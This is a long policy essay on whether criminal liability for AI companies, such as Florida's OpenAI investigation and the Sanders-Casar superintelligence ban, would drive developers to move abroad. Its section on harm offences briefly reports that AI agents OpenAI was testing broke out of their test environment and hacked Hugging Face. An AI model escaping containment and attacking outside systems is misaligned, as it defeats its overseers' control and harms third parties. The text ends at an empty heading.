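# Would criminal liability for AI drive developers abroad?

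## What criminal liability for AI could cover, and what leaving a country means

Criminal liability for artificial intelligence means that a state can prosecute the companies that build AI systems, or the people who run and staff them, for what those systems do or for building them at all. Lawmakers in the United States and the United Kingdom proposed several such offences in 2026, and Florida's attorney general opened an investigation under existing law. Opponents often object that criminal liability would lead to jurisdictional flight, in which developers move the company, its operations or its people to a country without such an offence.

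A legislator has to take the objection seriously because even a just law could fail if it drove developers abroad. The country would lose the industry, its tax revenue and its inspectors' access to the laboratories, while the dangerous systems would still exist elsewhere. If developers would have stayed anyway, a legislator who softened a bill to keep them would have given up deterrence for nothing. Whether developers would leave may well depend on the law and the kind of move, since "criminal liability" covers laws that work in very different ways and a company can "leave" a country in at least five senses.

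### Companies and individuals

A prosecutor may pursue corporate liability, personal liability or both. A court can fine a liable company, supervise it or take away its right to trade, and it can imprison an executive, engineer or researcher who is personally liable.

A company acts only through people, so the law needs a rule for deciding whose crimes count as the company's. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) contrasts two such rules. American law holds a company responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit. English law focuses on senior managers, and the UK Parliament widened that rule in section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Since 29 June, an organisation has been guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Both rules require a human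 offender, and there may not be one when an AI system breaks into a computer network without being told to.

Personal liability usually requires proof of what the individual did and knew, though American law has an exception. The Supreme Court upheld convictions of senior officers for their employees' violations in *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975). An officer could be convicted without taking part in the violation or knowing of it, but could escape liability by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. But Slabe points out that the court has largely confined criminal liability without fault to public welfare and regulatory offences with modest penalties, so the exception would be a doubtful basis for a long prison sentence.

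### Harm caused and development forbidden

Some offences punish harm that an AI system has caused, while others punish making a forbidden system, even if it has not yet harmed anyone.

Slabe's own proposal is an offence of harm that would apply to companies. He wrote it after AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use. The company would then avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe takes this structure from the UK offence of failing to prevent fraud. He expects few convictions and intends the offence to change how companies handle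 risk.

Florida is testing how far existing criminal law applies to AI companies. In April 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors reviewed the ChatGPT logs of Phoenix Ikner, the alleged gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), his office relied on the state's rule that a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as responsible as the perpetrator. Its subpoena demanded OpenAI's policies on users' threats and organisation charts listing executives and senior managers on three dates. Uthmeier described the question as one of OpenAI's responsibility, but the charts would also help prosecutors identify individuals.

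The theory's weak point is intent. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that aiding and abetting typically requires a deliberate act intended to help the crime succeed, and that knowing about misuse is not enough. American prosecutors convicted officers of Backpage, a classified-ads site, with evidence that staff had edited prostitution ads and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. They dropped their case against FedEx four days into the trial, although the indictment alleged that the company had kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings. Prosecutors have also struggled to hold manufacturers directly liable for recklessness. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford over a fatal fuel-tank fire in a Pinto, and after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver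 but found no basis for charging the company. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot looks more like FedEx than Backpage, though Florida's courts could read their statute more broadly.

Uthmeier has since proposed legislation that would make a company liable when an AI product it owns, controls or distributes takes part in a crime, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. The penalties fall on companies and consist of fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of the company's activity in the state. The legislature cannot consider the proposal before March unless someone calls a special session. Florida is also suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and in September it asked for an injunction against the development of new models without safety guardrails. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took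 the Lead in Battling Big Tech* describes that suit as civil, so it carries no risk of prison.

The House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, backed a broader proposal in March 2026. Baroness Kidron's amendment, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), would have made it an offence to create or supply a chatbot that produces language promoting terrorism, or one that nobody had assessed for that risk. The maximum sentence was five years. The amendment combined the two kinds of offence, since the part on risk assessment required no harmful output. It also didn't specify who would go to prison. In the same debate, Lord Davies of Gower, speaking for the Conservatives, asked whether it would be the engineer who built the chatbot, the employee who pressed "publish", the senior managers, the investors or the chief executive.

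The amendment did not become law. MPs rejected the chatbot offences in April, but they backed criminal liability for senior executives whose companies fail to remove intimate images published without consent, according to Figueiredo's *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (2026). On 16 April the Lords voted by 121 to 115 against insisting on the chatbot offences, according to UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). A note by the law firm Wiggin, *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* (2026), mistakenly lists the offence as part of the Act. Ministers instead took a power to bring AI services under the Online Safety Act, where the main sanction is a company penalty of up to 10% of global revenue, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026). Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by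 the end of 2026 unless they have laid draft regulations before then.

The clearest offence of prohibited development is in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced, with its full text, later that month. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a maximum of 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains the corporate penalty as forced dissolution and loss of the company's charter. Both penalties also apply to anyone who attempts to circumvent the ban, and a prosecutor might treat moving a training run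 overseas as circumvention. The sponsors plainly considered that developers might go abroad, because the bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to stop such development anywhere.

How many developers the ban would cover depends on its definition of superintelligence, and the sponsors have given two. Their summary covers a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Their statement on introducing the bill, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. The first definition is much broader and might already cover an existing model. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president saying the company's newest model could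 be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress.

Bans on making AI tools exist on a small scale. The UK's Crime and Policing Act makes it a crime to make or supply a generator of fake intimate images. A similar offence of making, supplying or possessing a generator of child sexual abuse images had still not come into force in July 2026. Both offences target tools made for one illegal use, and they pose no obvious difficulty for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

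### Five things that can move

A company that says it will leave a country may mean moving its share listing, its legal seat (the place under whose law it is incorporated), its operations or its people, or ending sales to customers there. The effect on its criminal exposure varies considerably among these.

| What moves | Offence of harm caused in the country | Offence of developing a forbidden system |
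|---|---|---|
| Share listing | No change | No change |
| Legal seat | Guilt unchanged; dissolution may become harder to impose | The same |
| Operations | Little change while the systems still reach victims in the country | Large reduction for future work, unless the law covers development abroad |
| People | Arrest becomes harder; past offences stand | The same, and future work abroad may fall outside the law |
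| Sales | Reduction, though not to zero | No change while development continues in the country |

Where a company lists its shares matters only for offences tied to the listing, such as false statements to investors. The legal seat matters a little more, because a government can cancel a charter granted under its own law, but it can only close a foreign company's local business and seize assets within reach. Moving the legal seat, known as redomiciling, does not by itself remove guilt. Section 250 of the UK Act expressly covers bodies incorporated abroad, with an exception for some conduct wholly outside the UK.

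For offences based on harm, the victim's location matters more than the laboratory's. Florida has been able to investigate OpenAI, which has its headquarters in California. A developer that moved its researchers and data centres overseas but kept selling to the same customers would be in much the same position, subject to the rules on foreign conduct and extradition. Even withdrawing from the market would leave some exposure, because AI agents can cause harm without being sold. The agents that harmed Hugging Face were being tested internally.

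Offences of prohibited development differ because the crime is the training or building itself, so a company that moves its operations does its future work outside the country where that work is a crime. If the home law does not cover what the company does overseas, the company could in principle develop the forbidden system abroad and still serve customers at home, unless the law also forbids deployment, as the Sanders-Casar bill does.

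### When leaving pays

A simple inequality, the exit condition, puts these considerations together:

(q_stay − q_leave) × L > C

Here q_stay is the probability of conviction if the developer stays, and q_leave is the probability if it leaves. L is the loss from a conviction, and C is the cost of leaving, including lost markets. The left-hand side is the reduction in expected punishment, and the developer gains by leaving only if that reduction exceeds C.

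A severe penalty alone is therefore not enough to drive anyone out. If a move leaves the probability of conviction unchanged, as a change of listing normally would, the left-hand side is zero however large L is. With an offence of harm, q falls substantially only if the developer also gives up its customers in the country, which raises C steeply. The inequality is simplified in that it holds L constant, although L may fall once a company has moved its assets out of reach, and it ignores how much more people fear prison than its probability alone would warrant.

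It also leaves out a choice that every developer has, which is to stay and obey. Suppose that obedience costs K and lowers the probability of conviction to q_safe. Staying then costs K + q_safe × L, leaving costs C + q_leave × L, and leaving pays only if

(q_safe − q_leave) × L > C − K

Under Slabe's offence, K is the cost of reasonable precautions. For a frontier developer, that is likely to be far less than the cost of emigrating, and taking the precautions gives it a defence. Under a ban, obeying the law brings q_safe close to zero, but K becomes everything that the forbidden work would have earned. The developer is then better off leaving if K is greater than C + q_leave × L. A company that expects enormous profits from superintelligence might meet that condition even if the prison term were short, so the claim that developers would stay is harder to defend for a ban.

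All of these quantities also differ between the company and the person who decides for it. A company's L is money, contracts and at worst its existence, and its C includes data centres, staff and customers. An executive's L may be years in prison, a penalty his employer cannot take on for him. His q may be lower than the company's, because a prosecutor must usually prove what he personally knew. He can reduce it further by resigning, which is far easier than emigrating.

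An executive may have less reason to leave than the company does, or more. If only the company is liable, as under Slabe's offence or Uthmeier's proposal, the fine comes out of the shareholders' money and the executive has little personal reason to move. If he faces 20 years in prison, he may want to move the company even when that would ruin it, since most of C would fall on other people. A board that saw this could replace him with someone willing to stay. Researchers weigh their own L and C. Several employees of AI companies, including a member of OpenAI's safety staff, endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill, so some researchers may not see the law as a threat. But these employees chose to come forward, so their support is weak evidence of how their colleagues would act.

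## The case that criminal exposure would drive AI developers abroad

In 2023 more than 150 executives warned the European Parliament in an open letter that the draft AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, could lead to "highly innovative companies moving their activities abroad". The signatories included the chief executives of Renault and Siemens and Meta's chief AI scientist, according to Fortune. The passages Fortune quoted complain of "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks" but do not mention criminal penalties. The executives' warning was about regulation in general. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), a game-theory paper, also refers to regulation in general when it suggests that companies may relocate to avoid especially burdensome rules. It leaves competition between regulatory blocs for future modelling.

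In The Garrison Center's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech*, the libertarian commentator Thomas Knapp urged AI companies to "re-domicile" and move their operations out of the US government's reach. He was responding to an export-control directive of June 2026, which ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Criminal liability played no part in his argument. Knapp advised companies to offer investment in infrastructure in return for a promise of non-interference, but he named no country that would make the promise. He cited the fight against American controls on exporting encryption in the 1990s, but this precedent gives him little support because, by his own account, the opponents won with help from American courts.

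Critics of the Sanders-Casar bill make the different claim that a national ban would leave the work to foreigners. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, said China would not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States did. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, wrote that a domestic ban would leave Americans vulnerable while companies like China's DeepSeek "keep moving". Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, called a permanent, unilateral ban "a guarantee of leaving the US behind", although he favours a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary. Some supporters of a ban on superintelligence share part of the worry. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* objects to restricting data centres partly because developers could still build dangerous systems elsewhere.

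None of these critics based their argument on the prison terms, and their claim doesn't require any American company to move, since DeepSeek is already in China. Foreign rivals would have much the same opportunity if the United States enforced its ban only with fines. The objection therefore applies to any unilateral ban, whatever its penalties, and is far weaker against an offence that punishes harm but lets development continue. To argue against criminal liability in particular, critics would have to show that the threat of prison would drive abroad people who would stay if they faced only fines.

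### Why prison might count for more than a fine

An employer can pay an executive's legal bills and raise his salary to make up for the risk of prosecution, but neither the employer nor an insurer can serve his sentence. A 1% chance of the 20-year maximum in the Sanders-Casar bill averages out to about ten weeks in prison, and an executive who judged the risk by that average might accept it for enough money. But what he would actually face is a small chance of losing most of his remaining career and missing his children's youth, and many people would give up a great deal to avoid that.

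The exit condition can allow for this dread with a weight, w:

w × (q_stay − q_leave) × L > C

If w is 1, the executive judges the risk by its average. If w is 10, he values a one-percentage-point cut in the probability of conviction as much as someone with a w of 1 would value a ten-point cut. The risk also accumulates, so an executive who faced a 1% chance of conviction every year would face a chance of nearly 10% over a decade.

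The Sanders-Casar bill would expose a fairly wide group to this risk. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the prison terms would apply to certain company "decisionmakers" and to unaffiliated individuals who violate the law recklessly, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that they meant to break it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) says the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can do that, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw systems the leading laboratories already have. Tom's Guide reads the bill more narrowly and says it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot.

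An executive who couldn't predict how a court would interpret the law couldn't rely on caution to keep him out of prison, and might see leaving as the only safe course. If the offence were clearer and had a workable defence, the same fear would give him a strong reason to take precautions and stay. The argument that fear of prison would drive developers abroad is therefore much stronger for a broad or vague ban than for criminal liability in general.

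### Who decides and who pays

Suppose an executive could escape the risk of prison by moving his company abroad. The move would cost the company $10 billion and save it $1 billion in expected penalties, for a net loss of $9 billion. He would bear $90 million of that loss if he owned 1% of the shares, or $9 million if he owned 0.1%. If he would pay more than his share of the loss to avoid the risk of prison, he would gain from the move even though the other shareholders would lose.

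A board could replace the executive, but his successor would face the same law. The directors would have to find someone less afraid of prison, or pay more. They might be afraid too, if a court counted them as decision-makers. According to Reason, even investors could be at risk, because the bill prohibits funding a forbidden system. Directors and investors would normally stop an executive from wasting the company's money, but in that case they might agree with him.

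This argument holds only if an executive would rather move the company than resign. Founders are more likely than hired managers to feel that way, but they also tend to own more of the company and so would bear more of the cost of moving it. The conflict of interest is real, but it may be weakest among the executives most determined to keep control.

### Portable work and willing hosts

A software company can move abroad more easily than a car maker because it can copy its code and trained models to another country and fly its engineers out, without leaving a factory behind. ACT | The App Association's *Antitrust at a Crossroads* warns that under heavier American rules "capital and talent will migrate to more innovation-friendly jurisdictions", though the paper is about competition law.

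*Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) describes how this might have worked for initial coin offerings, in which companies raised money by selling digital tokens. In July 2017 American securities regulators signalled that they might treat such tokens as securities. The paper argues that issuers could credibly shift to Europe because anyone in the world could buy the tokens and moving the sale was potentially cheap. It also cautions that a change at that date in where sales took place could have other explanations. A token sale needs little more than a website and a few people, so the parallel fits an AI company's software and staff much better than its data centres.

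Similar warnings predate the current AI industry. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes testimony by Litan that no privacy agency could discipline website operators who moved their servers offshore, and a warning by Komaitis that burdensome British rules would push hosting companies abroad. The EU tried to close this route by applying the AI Act to foreign providers if they intend people in the EU to use their systems' output. This may not stop companies, because they can base themselves in a permissive country and reach customers in a restrictive one through intermediaries, as the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog points out.

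Other governments would try to recruit AI developers. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon cancelled the company's contract. The mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, then wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, inviting the company to expand in the city, according to City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London*. British officials drew up proposals for a larger London office and a second share listing, according to ServerNews' *Британцы пытаются «заманить» к себе Anthropic после конфликта с Пентагоном*, which cites the Financial Times. In June, after Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's best models, Austria urged the EU to explore hosting the company, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*.

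Criminal law played only a small part in these events. IO+'s *Anthropic is a better fit for Europe than for the US* (2026) reported that President Trump threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences if it did not cooperate while federal agencies stopped using its models. The British proposals would have done little to protect an executive worried about American prosecutors, and officials thought even the second listing very unlikely. According to *ZDA privabljajo številne najboljše evropske podjetnike*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, Anthropic was still an American company when it raised a record sum in its initial public offering later that year.

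### Companies founded elsewhere

A founder who has not yet hired anyone or signed a lease can choose almost any country at little cost, so even a slightly lower expected punishment abroad is enough reason to go there. Georg Ringe, a law professor at the University of Hamburg, made a similar point about the AI Act, telling Fortune that large companies had enough lawyers to cope but that startups might "think twice of either doing anything, or doing it in Europe". If he is right, a country could lose future AI companies without any existing company leaving, and counting relocations would not measure that loss.

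Existing companies could also stay but expand abroad. *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for record amounts of London office space in 2026. ServerNews put Anthropic's British staff at about 200, including 60 researchers, and said that London would become OpenAI's largest research base outside the United States. No criminal law had prompted this expansion. It shows how easily AI companies can grow abroad, but also why such growth is poor evidence of flight unless it speeds up after a law changes.

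Founders' choices are just as hard to interpret. Delo attributes European founders' moves to the United States to money, the usual explanation. One of its examples is Philip Johnston, a Briton who co-founded Starcloud, an American company working on data centres in space. If a country passed a criminal law while its investors were becoming more cautious, either change might reduce the number of new companies.

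If the offence is causing harm, founding a company abroad gives little protection when the company still sells to customers in the country it avoided. If the offence covers only frontier systems, a startup may be years from building one, and its founder may think little about the risk. A country seems most likely to lose companies unnoticed, because founders start them elsewhere, under a ban that applies to small developers from the start.

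### Arbitrage and fragmentation

A government worried that developers will leave could extend its law to companies abroad, but they might then withdraw from its market. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this as a game between governments and companies. The government decides whether to regulate, and companies then decide whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or step up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to foreign conduct that has effects at home. Companies can respond by leaving the market. They are more likely to comply when evasion would cost them more or when they fear that the government will step up enforcement.

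When many governments regulate AI at once, each faces a trade-off. If a government regulates strictly but tolerates evasion, it invites regulatory arbitrage, in which companies arrange where or how they work so that lighter rules apply to them. Insisting on its own rules whatever the consequences contributes to fragmentation, in which companies have to build separate products for separate countries or abandon some markets, losing the economies of scale that have made AI models cheap to develop for the whole world. *AI regulation* (Lancieri 2025), the academic article behind the model, argues that competition to lead in AI will force governments and companies to weigh these risks against each other.

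The Sanders-Casar bill would have the United States seek common international rules, which would ease the trade-off. Lancieri and colleagues think countries are unlikely to agree on such rules in the short to medium term because AI is too closely tied to national security and industrial policy. They expect countries to insist on their own rules in the areas that matter most to them, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate selectively in others. They also suggest that the Trump administration's removal of earlier safety rules in January 2025 may have encouraged companies to shift operations to the United States. If so, an American criminal law would apply in the country that now gains most from regulatory arbitrage.

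The model covers regulation in general, not prison. Criminal penalties would make evasion riskier but leave the burden of compliance largely unchanged, so they should push companies towards compliance where it is possible. Some might prefer to leave under a ban, but the model's examples of withdrawal are weak evidence that they would. Google and Meta gave up a foreign market when they pulled out of China rather than comply with its censorship laws, whereas an American developer fleeing American law would have to leave its home country.

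### What flight would look like

If the case for flight is right, its effects should show up in other industries where lawmakers have made executives or professionals personally liable, and in places where a burden has fallen on people who could easily leave:

- More companies should leave, or stay away, after a law threatens executives with prison than after a law that threatens only fines. The companies that the law newly covers should account for most of the change.
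- Executives and skilled staff should refuse exposed jobs, demand more pay for them or emigrate. If they resign and equally able successors take over on similar terms, they may dread prison without the company having any reason to move.
- Some companies should move at their shareholders' expense. Their share prices should fall when they announce the move, and such moves should be more common where the people deciding own few shares.
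- Companies that threaten to leave over a law should often go once it passes.
- Businesses with little equipment, such as crypto exchanges, should leave more readily than businesses tied to large sites. Their founders should also become harder to convict.
- The share of new companies founded abroad should rise after the law passes, relative to similar countries without one, and by more than differences in funding can explain.

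## The case that developers would stay, or gain little by leaving

Developers might stay for either of two reasons. A frontier developer may be unable to leave, because most of the chips, investors, staff and customers it needs are in one country, whose government would stop it from going. Or it may be able to leave but gain little, because the law could still apply to its sales, to the harm it caused or to staff who are citizens of the country it left. In the exit condition, the first reason makes C very large, and the second keeps q_leave close to q_stay. Either could be enough to keep a developer at home, so opponents of criminal liability have to answer both.

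### Why a frontier developer may be unable to leave

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an early 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes this argument about US companies. It considers restrictive federal regulation as a motive for leaving, but not prison terms for developers.

According to the essay, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property to escape the American government's control. If it kept relying on American cloud providers, for instance, the government could put pressure on it through them. The president could stop most of the move without asking Congress, by forbidding the company to take its chips abroad and blocking the payments it needed to make. Breaking these orders can lead to prison, so an executive who moved the company to avoid one criminal charge would risk facing another for the move itself.

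A company could hardly move abroad in secret. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, whereas a frontier developer would need to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of people. Any bank, cloud provider or shipping company that helped would also face legal risk.

The company could instead abandon its American assets and start again abroad. Redwood Research thinks it would then lose its competitive position unless it was already extremely far ahead. The US government could threaten to cut off chip manufacturers' access to American equipment and software if they kept supplying the company. Major international banks would have to refuse to serve the company or lose their business in the United States. The company could not legally take its trained models, and what its staff remembered would probably not be enough for it to catch up.

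Finally, the essay predicts that the government would use these powers. It compares a frontier developer's departure to the weapons manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, and notes that the White House has called AI dominance a "national security imperative". If the prediction is right, companies can no longer use the threat of leaving to bargain over regulation.

Later events give the prediction some support. In June 2026, the government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, soon after an executive order had explicitly barred mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). One reader of the Redwood essay had objected that export controls did not seem to cover model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The controls suggest that the government can close such a gap quickly. But Anthropic was staying,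 so the controls are only indirect evidence of how the government would treat a company that was leaving.

### Staff can leave without the company

Readers' strongest objection was that staff could leave even if the company could not. Mistral, a French AI company, was founded by former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind and has hired many more. The United States has let companies like it recruit from American laboratories and buy American chips, and has sometimes supported them. The essay's author conceded that staff could probably move abroad, including to foreign companies. He replied that they could not take the models, the money or enough chips with them, and that mass departures would provoke a stronger political reaction than the small number now leaving.

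This concession weakens the argument more when the law is criminal, because the people who risk prison can take a job in Paris without moving any chips. In his reply, the author doesn't explain how the government would stop people who had broken no law from working in an allied country. His argument therefore supports the claim that American companies would stay, but it is much weaker evidence that their researchers would.

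Another reader suggested that a company could move to Europe and keep renting American data centres. The essay's answer is that the government could still restrict what those data centres did for the company. If development were banned, the forbidden training would also still take place on American soil. The managers would be harder to arrest, but the company would gain little.

Readers also doubted the government's resolve, because it was allowing chip sales to China and data centre construction in the Middle East. The author thought these cases were different because American chip companies profit from exports, whereas the country would gain little from losing a frontier developer. The government can also tighten chip exports later but would find it hard to make a company come back. This is plausible, but it is a guess about what future presidents would do.

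Over several years, the location of existing chips matters less than where companies install new ones. A discussion published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, suggests that developers may want some data centres abroad to reduce their political risk in the United States, but can diversify only a little. Long contracts also make it harder to move. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, says Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable.

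The argument is much weaker for a small country. A developer there might already rent its chips from American companies and raise its money abroad, so it would have little to leave behind except offices and staff. Its government could not threaten the world's chip manufacturers or banks. Legislators there would have to take a threat to leave more seriously than legislators in the United States, where it may be a bluff.

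### How the law can reach a company that has left

A government can write a criminal law that applies to companies and people abroad. If the offence depends on sales, it applies to anyone who offers the product to residents. If it depends on effects, a developer is liable for harm in the country even if it built the system elsewhere. If it depends on nationality, it covers the country's citizens even when they work overseas. The government may still need extradition to bring a defendant to court.

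In a letter opposing SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, OpenAI predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. State Senator Scott Wiener dismissed this as a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any business serving Californians, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reported. The bill would have required companies to test AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and to limit any significant risks they found. An early version also made it a crime to lie to the government. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, published by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, called threats of perjury "a surefire way to force developers to flee California". Wiener's reply is a good answer to a company that wants to escape the bill's duties, but it doesn't address the worry that engineers would look for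 better opportunities elsewhere.

Wiener's reply relied on the attraction of a large market, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford has studied in the case of the European Union. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, described how EU rules spread through global commerce without other countries' agreement. Companies obey the rules in order to sell in Europe, and often find it easiest to follow them everywhere. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions for this:

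- The government controls a consumer market so large that few global companies can afford to give it up.
- It has institutions capable of turning that market power into effective rules.
- It has the political will to make strict rules.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move. Consumers stay where they are, but capital can go elsewhere.
- Companies would rather follow one standard worldwide than make a different product for each market.

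The condition about mobility helps explain why an offence of harm is harder to escape than a ban on training. Researchers and capital can move, but customers will not move abroad to use a chatbot. If the ban also covers deployment, as it does in the Sanders-Casar bill, a developer could escape it only by moving abroad and giving up its American customers.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied Bradford's theory to the EU's draft AI Act. They cited an official estimate that compliance would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and another study's estimate of up to 17%. They expected companies to pay this rather than leave because the European market is so large. For some products, companies would have to build compliance in early, which would make it expensive to maintain a separate version for other countries. Even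 critics accept that the EU's market gives it this power. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) objects that the EU uses access to its market to impose rules on countries that had no say in them.

Neither Bradford's theory nor its application to the AI Act covers the threat of prison. A company may be willing to pay 10% more to keep a profitable market, but an executive who could go to prison might prefer to give the market up. The interests of executives and shareholders again conflict, but withdrawing from one country's market is far easier than emigrating.

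A developer is more likely to withdraw from a small market than a large one. Suppose it makes $10 billion a year in profit, and selling in a country with criminal liability for AI adds $500 million a year in expected penalties. The developer should withdraw if the country supplies 2% of its profit, or $200 million, but stay if it supplies 40%, or $4 billion. A small country is therefore less able to make developers follow its law by applying it to sales there, just as it has less power to stop a company from moving.

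A law that depends only on sales stops applying to a developer that leaves the market. The developer could still be liable if its agents broke into a computer in the country, and a law based on nationality could still cover some of its staff. But a developer that hired only foreigners, sold only elsewhere and caused no harm in the country would escape these laws. International agreements like those the Sanders-Casar bill calls for would raise q_leave only in the countries that enforced them.

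### What developers could do instead of moving

The simplest alternative to moving is to obey the law. Recent AI safety laws require fairly little of large companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require them to disclose rules for how models should behave, publish a safety policy and protect whistleblowers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. A criminal offence of causing harm would probably cost more to comply with, though far less than a ban. The forum post *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* draws a similar distinction between clarifying developers' liability for harm, which need not slow American AI progress, and strong regulation of large training runs, which would.

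A developer could also withhold a single risky product and keep selling the rest. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that suppliers might delay or avoid launching some AI products in the EU and release them elsewhere first. The company would lose only the revenue from the withheld product, but it would not be protected if the offence also covered internal use, as Slabe's would.

For an executive, resigning is usually less disruptive than emigrating. He loses a salary and perhaps some shares, but he keeps his home and can work for a company that the law doesn't cover. He remains liable for what he has already done. A company can make resignations less likely by reassigning duties so that the person responsible for safety has the authority and staff to do the job properly. It could also misuse reassignment to shift the legal risk to a subordinate with no real power. Under the rule in *Park*, that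 subordinate might have a defence, but the chief executive might not.

Companies can also try to change the law. Wiener replaced SB 1047's criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one after the industry complained. In a coalition letter, the trade association CCIA (2024) acknowledged that amendments had touched on the perjury issue but still opposed the bill, mainly over developers' liability for models that other people had modified. The industry won this concession without any company moving, and its continued opposition suggests that the criminal penalty was not its main concern.

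Anthropic has also fought the federal government without leaving. After the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, its chief executive promised to challenge the decision in American courts, according to City AM. The company won an injunction, which the Pentagon appealed, according to AI News, a trade site. Anthropic has since given members of Congress a draft bill that would require officials to go to a federal court to block a dangerous model, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Смерть 50 человек или миллиард убытков*, which cites Politico. The bill would also override some state laws. These examples show that a developer can go to court and propose legislation before it considers moving, though the disputes were not about criminal liability for AI.

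### Where the two sides disagree

Evidence from other industries and from the AI supply chain can test these disagreements:

| Question | If developers would flee | If they would stay or gain little |
|---|---|---|
| Do companies leave, or stay away, when executives become personally liable? | Many do, and more than after a law that threatens only fines | Few do, and most comply or reassign duties |
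| Do companies that threaten to relocate go? | Often | Rarely, because threatening is a cheap way to lobby |
| Do skilled people emigrate when a burden falls on them personally? | Enough do to weaken the industry | Most stay, resign or change jobs |
| Do staff and operations follow when a company changes its legal seat? | Usually | Rarely, so the company's exposure hardly changes |
| Do founders who work offshore escape prosecution? | Usually | Seldom, if they keep customers in the country they left |
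| Could a frontier developer find enough chips, money and staff elsewhere? | Yes, within a few years | No, or only by falling behind |
| Would its home government let it go? | Yes, or it would fail to prevent the move | No, at least in the United States |

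## Whether Sarbanes-Oxley drove companies to list abroad

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after large accounting frauds at Enron and other companies. Under the Act, executives who knowingly approved false accounts faced up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in the Sanders-Casar bill. Within a few years, politicians and stock exchange executives said the Act had driven foreign companies from New York to London.

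A foreign company with shares on its home exchange could add a second listing abroad, known as a cross-listing, and could choose London over New York without moving its headquarters or staff. Going elsewhere was therefore far easier than it would be for an AI developer. If personal criminal liability drives companies away, it should have driven cross-listings away from New York.

### What the Act required

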